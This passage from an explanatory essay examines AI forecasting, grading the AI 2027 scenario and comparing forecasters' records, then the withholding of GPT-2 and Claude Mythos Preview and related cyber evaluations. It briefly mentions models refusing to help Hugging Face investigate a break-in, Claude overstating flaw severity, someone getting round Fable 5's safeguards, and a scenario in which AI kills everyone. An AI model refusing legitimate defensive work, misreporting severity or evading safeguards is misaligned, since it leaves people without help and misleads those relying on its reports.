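Cotra expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. In April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which AI progresses very fast, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI that can take over the company's programming, then its research. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which people slow its development in time to prevent that.

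Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he foresaw several developments in AI. Eli Lifland, another of the five, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND.

### What the authors said about 2027

AI 2027 calls predicting superhuman AI "an impossible task", but its authors said they were aiming for accuracy and offered prizes for rival scenarios. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence to arrive (the mode), but thought it more likely than not that it would arrive later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started writing and 2028 by the time they finished. They mentioned this in a footnote and kept the story's dates because changing them would have meant a lot of rewriting.

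A forecast's most likely year can be years earlier than its median when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028. He gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his median was 2030.

Many people missed the distinction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports substantial errors in several news articles, including one in the Guardian headed "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The journalists were not entirely to blame, because *AI 2027* had the year in its title and most of the uncertainty in a footnote. Its authors added a clearer note near the top of the page in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

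Choosing an early date can still be reasonable. A one-in-four chance of something this serious justifies a warning, just as a 10% chance of a pandemic did in 1976. Critics of AI 2027 worried instead that in 2028 people might dismiss everyone concerned about AI because the year in the title had passed.

### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company's valuation in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

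In February 2026, they estimated that progress across all the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised that to a preliminary estimate of about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including the prediction that coding agents would take instructions like employees but often bungle the work.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. It comes from averaging categories of prediction, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had reasons for preferring the lower figure, but the choice of average changed the result as much as five months of new data did.

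The result on one measure depended on which version of their forecast the authors used. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of programming tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. This "time horizon" grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which they had drawn wrongly.

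By August the team was giving a range of 70–90%, but it had dropped some older predictions from the calculation. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of which was among the clearest misses. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Some of the improvement since February may therefore come from dropping those predictions.

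The authors were also grading their own predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that the world was only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, but it covered just the earliest predictions, which were the easiest to check.

The most important measure in the AI 2027 scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speedup turns steady progress into an explosion. In February it was only about 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, partly because its authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

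### The November reversal

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an 11-week METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

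In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI with the best human team in the world. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%.

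The evidence is weaker than the change of mind suggests. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the tests are assumed to be. At 1.1, AI would have added only 8% to the pace. METR described the 80% as a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence that extra computing power had not caused the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that timelines should be shorter, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

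A single figure for the pace of progress was a poor guide to the date. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February that at 65% of the predicted pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if they allowed for slower growth in computing and staff. Those dates would hold only if the pace stayed at 65% of the prediction, but progress in the AI 2027 scenario depends on a feedback loop that might start late and then move quickly.

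The new forecast may also never get a fair test, because it assumes no substantial slowdown and its authors are calling for a pause in frontier AI development.

### How other forecasters did

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than AI 2027 did, and so far their forecasts have been less accurate. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared several groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), drawing partly on a forecasting panel he had joined in August 2025.

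| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
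| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

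The general public and superforecasters, who have top records in tournaments on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and subject experts to forecast dangers to humanity and events that could be checked sooner. The superforecasters greatly underestimated how much companies would spend on AI and how fast it would improve. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that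 happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%.

Being good at forecasting in general does not seem to solve the problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet they underestimate AI progress too. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set in mathematics, that year. One such miss proves little, but a long run of misses in the same direction is harder to excuse. (Scott Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in this comparison.)

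These misses are less independent than they look in the table, because when AI progress speeds up generally, scores, time horizons and revenue all rise together. Todd's comparison also covers 18 months of unusually fast progress. Anyone who leaned towards high numbers would look good over such a period, though the same habit would have made them look foolish if progress had slowed.

That seemed quite possible at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) thought in August 2025 that progress that year had probably been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Todd says he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often split the difference, which made his early forecasts too low. Splitting the difference was still a sensible response to that uncertainty.

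The forecasters who expected slower progress were also right about some things. Most expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it hasn't.

### Politics and catastrophe

Success at forecasting capabilities may not carry over to other subjects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario mostly held up and the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and training runs costing over $100 million. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, which did not happen on nearly the scale he feared. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still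 compete with one another.

Nardo thinks forecasters did well on capabilities because they took steady trends on a graph seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. There is no such graph for how voters will react to an AI accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate. The sample is only two scenarios led by the same person, and Nardo picked out the hits and misses informally. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters more as governments become more involved, because the date of superhuman AI then depends partly on what they do.

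Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to judge, because nobody can score them in time to use them. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found no clear relationship. The superforecasters' worse record on AI progress is therefore little reason to discount their lower figure.

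This is not evidence that the risk is low. The settled questions covered only a few years and did not test other things a forecast of extinction depends on, such as whether developers can control a system smarter than they are. Someone who was right about the speed of progress has earned some trust on that step of the argument for danger, but the other steps need their own evidence.

Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed two ways of dealing with this. One was to score people on their forecasts of early events that experts think are linked to the long-run danger. The other, reciprocal scoring, puts elite forecasters in separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median answer, so they can get feedback in days on a question about 2050. But if both teams share a blind spot, they will score very well and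 still be wrong, as two teams of superforecasters would have if each had put an Olympiad gold medal at 2%.

### When a famous hit is a bad sign

Correctly predicting something that hardly anyone expected can be a sign of poor judgement. The management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell writes that the Journal forecasters closest to conventional wisdom on interest rates and inflation were the most accurate overall. Those who became known as sages had got one or two bold predictions right but were wrong more often than not.

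According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this happens because people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. Suppose inflation jumps in 5 quarters out of 100. A cautious forecaster predicts 4 jumps and gets 2 right, while one who overreacts predicts 30 and gets 4 right.

| | Jumps predicted | Jumps caught | False alarms | Total errors in 100 quarters |
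|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Excitable forecaster | 30 | 4 of 5 | 26 | 27 |

The excitable forecaster makes more than five times as many errors, including 26 false alarms, but is twice as likely to have predicted any particular jump. If the two types are equally common and a journalist who hasn't seen the false alarms interviews someone who predicted the latest jump, the chance that this person is an excitable forecaster is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%.

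This applies to people known for one correct prediction about AI. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted AI's breakthrough in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one correct prediction is weak evidence that his next one will be.

This applies less well to Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have published dozens of predictions and graded both the failures and the successes. Their record shows some overreaction, since the world moved more slowly than they described for most of the period. But most of the cautious forecasters made larger errors in the other direction.

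Inflation also differs from AI capabilities in that it tends to return to a normal level after a jump, so a forecaster who stays near the consensus will usually do well. AI test scores have risen steadily for years, and people who kept expecting a return to normal kept being wrong. If the trend broke, that would change, and people who kept extrapolating it would raise a string of false alarms.

Repeated reversals can also be a sign that forecasters are overreacting. If they weigh each piece of news correctly, nobody should be able to predict which way they will move next. After *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding slipped to late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that it had returned to mid-2028 by April 2026. The team's dates moved much earlier again in November. This back-and-forth is a little suspicious, but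 the team has made only a few large revisions and gave concrete reasons for each, such as new measurements of the time horizon.

### The argument over the model

Some readers took the scenario seriously enough to change their lives. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, who had seen people do this and thought it was a mistake, wrote the most detailed attack on the forecast behind the scenario, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

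Much of the critique concerns a curve to which the authors gave about 40% of the weight in one of their two models. It starts with AI that can do 15-minute tasks. The length of task doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, whatever task length it starts from. One reader changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, and the most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. AI 2027 gave few reasons for choosing this curve. titotal fitted two curves to the same 11 data points almost equally well, and by 2030 one reached tasks of infinite length while the other reached tasks of a few months.

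The forecasters preferred their other model, but titotal found problems in it too. The model's description included a careful-looking extrapolation of scores on a research test, while the code used the forecasters' own estimates instead of the result.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, changed the write-up and paid titotal $500. He and Kokotajlo still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that their model was the best available. Lifland's revised model gave dates about two years later than the original had.

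The news of November 2026 does not settle this argument in AI 2027's favour. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the 45-month curve will be no better justified, but the arrival would count against titotal's expectation that the predictions would fail.

titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on "shoddy toy models" and should choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. Some who admired the technical critique rejected this advice. They replied that carrying on as normal is also a bet, and relies on an unstated forecast that nothing dramatic will happen soon. They also thought that the two kinds of error cost different amounts. A student who leaves a computer science degree to work on AI safety can usually recover if AI is slow to arrive, and so can someone who saves less for a few years. If AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, the loss could be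 enormous and permanent.

The reply is right that a crude forecast can be good enough when the action threshold is low. But people still need a probability, even when one mistake would be worse than the other. Someone deciding whether to put off having children, which for some people can't be undone, might reasonably want much better odds than someone deciding whether to cut their pension contributions. A model that can't distinguish 15% from 50% is little help in deciding whether to put off having children.

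False alarms can also do more harm than the people who raise them expect. A campaigner who tells officials to expect superintelligence in 2027 may find it harder to get a meeting in 2029, just as the CDC's warnings carried less weight after 1976. Even people who agree on the date therefore need to weigh ordinary career decisions and public warnings separately.

### A training course or a job in policy

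Suppose someone who wants to reduce the dangers of AI can either take a policy job now or spend two years on a training course first. In the job they do 1 unit of good a year. After the course they would do 2 units a year. Their work counts only until transformative AI arrives, because after that the important decisions have been made. If it arrives in T years, the job is worth T and the course is worth 2(T − 2), or nothing if T is below 2. The course is better when

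2(T − 2) > T, or T > 4 years.

| Years until transformative AI | Job now | Course first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Job |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Job |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Course |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | Course |
| 20 | 20 | 36 | Course |

Someone who forecasts 20 years when the truth is 10 is off by a decade but still makes the right choice, while someone who forecasts 5 years when the truth is 3 is off by only two years and makes the wrong one. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. If someone had treated these as dates for transformative AI, the small gap between them would have mattered more to this choice than the gap between 2040 and 2060.

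Choosing by a single date is risky, though. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI arrives in 2 years and a 40% chance that it takes 12. Someone who planned around the median, 2 years, would take the job. But the job is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12, or 6 units on average, and the course is worth 0.4 × 20, or 8. The course will probably be a waste of time, but it is still the better choice because it is worth 20 units if AI takes 12 years. With these two dates, the course is better as long as the chance of early arrival is below 80%.

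People who favour urgent work will object, as Open Philanthropy's defenders did, that work does more good if AI is about to arrive. If work counts ten times as much when AI arrives early, the job is worth 20 units in that case instead of 2, and the threshold falls from 80% to 29%.

A third option is to take the job and study in the evenings. Suppose they do 0.8 units a year for the four years this takes, and 2 units a year afterwards. The averages without the extra weight on early work are as follows.

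| Chance that AI arrives in 2 years rather than 12 | Job now | Course first | Job with evening study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 16 | 15.7 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 3.4 |

Evening study is best or nearly best in every row, so a person who chose it could largely ignore the argument about dates. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. The same reasoning supports some slow projects. A book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first.

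Such a compromise is not always possible. Someone who wants to influence the present American administration should join it or its allies now, while someone planning for the 2040s might do better to spend a decade becoming an expert. A person who tries to do half of each may be ineffective at both. An organisation can avoid this problem more easily than an individual because it can hire one person for each plan.

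## Withholding GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies sometimes act on their own warnings by withholding a model. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would misuse it. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after nine months, Anthropic put a model of similar ability on general sale after nine weeks, and no disaster followed in either case.

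Withholding a model can prevent harm, so the lack of apparent harm afterwards is harder to interpret than the absence of a pandemic after the 1976 vaccination programme. Some critics nevertheless concluded that the warnings about both models had been publicity.

### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model could continue a given opening in coherent prose for a page or more. This worked about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, though the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It was still a large advance. A former OpenAI intern recalls in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) searching an earlier system's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence.

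OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and at first published only a version with 8% as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It then released larger versions in stages.

| 2019 | Version published (parameters) | What OpenAI said about the risk |
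|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model as good as this one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI never put a probability on misuse, so nobody can score its forecast. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but as far as OpenAI could tell by November, nobody had done much harm with it.

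That was weak evidence, because machine-written text is hard to spot. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose that it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing and that one post in 1,000 came from GPT-2. Out of a million posts, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. A modest spam campaign could easily have gone unnoticed, though a very large one probably would not have.

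### Practice for stronger models

OpenAI also had a reason for withholding GPT-2 that did not depend on how dangerous the model was. It expected AI researchers to need rules for deciding what to publish as models improved, and it wanted to start working them out. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. By November other groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer offered much protection. OpenAI kept to its release schedule anyway, to give developers of later models a complete example to study.

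The two aims need separate judgements. Suppose staging the release does 10 units of harm by delaying research, and has a 3% chance of preventing misuse of GPT-2 that would do 100 units. The expected benefit is 3 units, so preventing misuse does not by itself justify the delay. But if there is also a 10% chance that a later company copies the practice and so avoids 200 units of harm, the total expected benefit is 23 units, and staging is worthwhile even though GPT-2 itself will almost certainly turn out harmless.

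This defence still relies on the forecast that others would copy OpenAI. Some did at first: OpenAI reported in August 2019 that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had chosen similar staged releases. But the practice did not last. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how companies came instead to test a model, add safeguards and then release it.

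Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract the media. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing replication, and Mark Riedl observed that secrecy made good work look even more impressive while preventing anyone from checking it. Withholding the model did harm science, because researchers rely on independent checks to find out whether a result holds up.

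The ease of rebuilding GPT-2 is only a partial objection to withholding it. OpenAI had acknowledged that others could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who could do so at first. The groups that had reproduced it by August had not published a full-size version either, so a spammer who could not train such a model still had to wait. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, seems about right in thinking that staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent.

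### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Anthropic had much more specific evidence of danger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that was 27 years old. Developers had already repaired several of the flaws, so outsiders could check that those were real.

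Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before other companies built similar models. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the expansion, predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

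On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to approved organisations. In October Anthropic opened a programme where security professionals can apply for three levels of access.

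### How large the advance was

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done before. The task would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

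No defenders were watching these networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests show that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly protected company once inside its network, but not whether it could defeat a bank's security team.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (plausibly 3 to 13), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in discovering flaws. In May, 21 major organisations reported serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate, but they were also spending far more to find them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched.

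The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them explains much of the disagreement. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, called a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on one common test solid but incremental progress. But on a test of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two. Scores on the test Newport cited were also close to the maximum, which would hide part of the difference between the models.

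### What defenders did with the time

Early access protects people only if defenders repair their software before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) says that partner companies with access to the model discovered more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

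Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic might have expected this, since curl's maintainer was already spending hours a day on AI-generated reports when the project began.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public record after almost five months. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws and sells data about them. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. Its ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard showed 421, so developers had fixed fewer than 2% by either count. Claude also overstated how serious the flaws were. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the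 maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

The 2% figure makes the project look worse than it was. The total comes from Anthropic's scans of open-source code and seems to leave out what partners repaired in their own products. It also includes minor flaws and many that nobody had yet checked. But the small number of repairs still weakens one argument for delay.

Suppose that holding back a model costs 10 units, and that attackers would do 1,000 units of damage with it if the warning is right. If defenders use the time to prevent half of this damage, waiting is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 2% chance of being right (10/500). If they prevent only 5%, the threshold is 20% (10/50). Anthropic also used the time to develop safeguards for Fable 5, and a count of patches does not include the value of those safeguards.

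### Marcus's argument from the lack of a disaster

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that a key demonstration was run with a normal protection turned off, that freely available models could already do some of the same things, and that the model was only incrementally better than recent ones. These objections were reasonable in April. Later evidence partly supports his point about freely available models, but Epoch AI's results count against his claim that the improvement was only incremental, at least for exploiting flaws.

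Marcus made a different argument in June, after Anthropic released Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that the world had not ended and that a model supposedly too dangerous to release was now on sale. He called this a routine of "scare, hype, release" and noted that several people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement later moved to Anthropic. They include Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark.

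The lack of a disaster in those two months is very weak evidence. Only selected organisations had the model, so a quiet spring was likely whether or not it was dangerous. Suppose the chance of two quiet months was 95% if the danger was real and 99% if Anthropic had exaggerated it. Someone who started at 50% should then put the chance that the danger was real at

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 49%.

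If Anthropic had instead released the model without limits, and the danger was real, the chance of two quiet months might have been only 20%. Two quiet months would then have lowered the estimated probability that the danger was real from 50% to 17%. Marcus treats the spring of 2026 as though it had followed a release without limits.

The release of Fable 5 does not contradict the warning either, because Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards. But on 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed strong enough safeguards, and a week later it said its own were ready. It had been testing them for weeks, so the June statement may have been out of date. Still, Marcus could have made a stronger argument from this timing than from the absence of a disaster.

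Marcus is also right that Anthropic had something to gain. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the company's caution might be justified but also had elements of a publicity stunt. A company that profits from warning of a danger might do so whether or not the danger is real, so its warning alone should not persuade anyone. But this is no reason to discount AISI's tests, since AISI does not sell the model.

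### What a quiet period could mean

The months without apparent harm could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, or that the precaution worked and made its warning a self-defeating forecast. The harm could also be still to come, or already happening unnoticed.

Records of real attacks provide limited evidence. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. They had used one of 126 published flaws from Anthropic's project. Overall, they exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, nearly the same number as in the two previous years. Garrity concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence so far.

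These figures are consistent with the danger having been exaggerated, but they would look much the same if the precaution had worked. They mostly describe flaws that defenders found and reported, whereas Anthropic feared what attackers would find with a model of their own. Less reassuringly, the typical time between a flaw's publication and evidence that attackers had used it fell from 120 days to 80, and Recorded Future (2026), a security company, reported that attacks using AI had become more visible in the first half of the year, though most still added AI to familiar methods.

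A better test is what happens when attackers get a comparable model that nobody controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test where Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%. It still trailed Fable 5 on a harder test of exploiting flaws, so it was not clearly Mythos Preview's equal.

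After the delay, Z.ai released the weights under an open licence, about 20 weeks after Anthropic's April announcement. Researchers could now compare attacks before and after that release on software whose makers had early access to Mythos Preview and on similar software whose makers did not.

| | Attacks on software with early access | Attacks on similar software without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic exaggerated the danger | Little change | Little change |
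| Early repairs worked | Little change | Increase |
| Withholding only delayed the harm | Increase | Increase |

The comparison would need to focus on the change in each group more than its level, because makers with early access tend to be large companies with good security teams and many attackers. Evidence of an attack also takes months to emerge. Garrity's exploitation figures stop at the end of June, before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so they cannot settle the question.

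Patching records would show whether early repairs could have prevented attacks. If a program's developers never fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found, repairs cannot explain why attackers did not exploit them. Detecting unnoticed attacks requires other methods, such as VulnCheck's network of deliberately vulnerable computers, which record what attackers do to them. It would also help to know how often other people find the same flaws independently. Developers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. If weaker models can find most of the rest, withholding Mythos Preview kept less from attackers than it seemed to.

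### The cost of waiting and the chance to reverse it

OpenAI had much less evidence in 2019 than Anthropic had in 2026. OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote convincing prose, but it had to guess whether fake text would do much damage or whether spammers even needed help. Anthropic could point to specific flaws and working attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, credited Anthropic with restraint but complained that it had not said how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic partly answered this in May, when it reported that about 91% of the 1,752 supposedly serious flaws that human experts had checked were real.

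Waiting also did less harm in 2019. Researchers went nine months without the best version of GPT-2, which had few practical uses. In 2026 the people who had to wait for Mythos Preview included those defending computer systems from attack. Schneier worried about medical devices and industrial equipment, where an attacker with specialist knowledge might get more from the model than Anthropic's staff could. The roughly fifty organisations with access could not supply all the expertise needed, and Anthropic, a private company, was deciding whose systems to protect first.

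Safeguards on released models can also hamper defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, the leading American models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai.

A company that withholds a model can release it later, but once it publishes the weights it cannot take them back. OpenAI's last step in 2019 was therefore permanent. Anthropic can still withdraw Fable 5, because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls or can cut off. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the problem was serious. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.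 The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The government's order may have been a mistake, but its effects lasted less than three weeks. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have achieved nothing. A company that can withdraw a model has good reason to accept a level of risk that would be too high for an open-weight release, although withdrawing the model does not undo attacks that have already happened.

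### Whether one false alarm weakens the next

Many people judged the 2026 warning partly by the one in 2019. To some extent this is sensible. Suppose a listener thinks a company equally likely to be careful, in which case 60% of its warnings are right, or promotional, in which case 10% are. The listener should give its first warning a 35% chance of being right. If that warning proves false, the chance that the company is careful falls from 50% to

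(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%,

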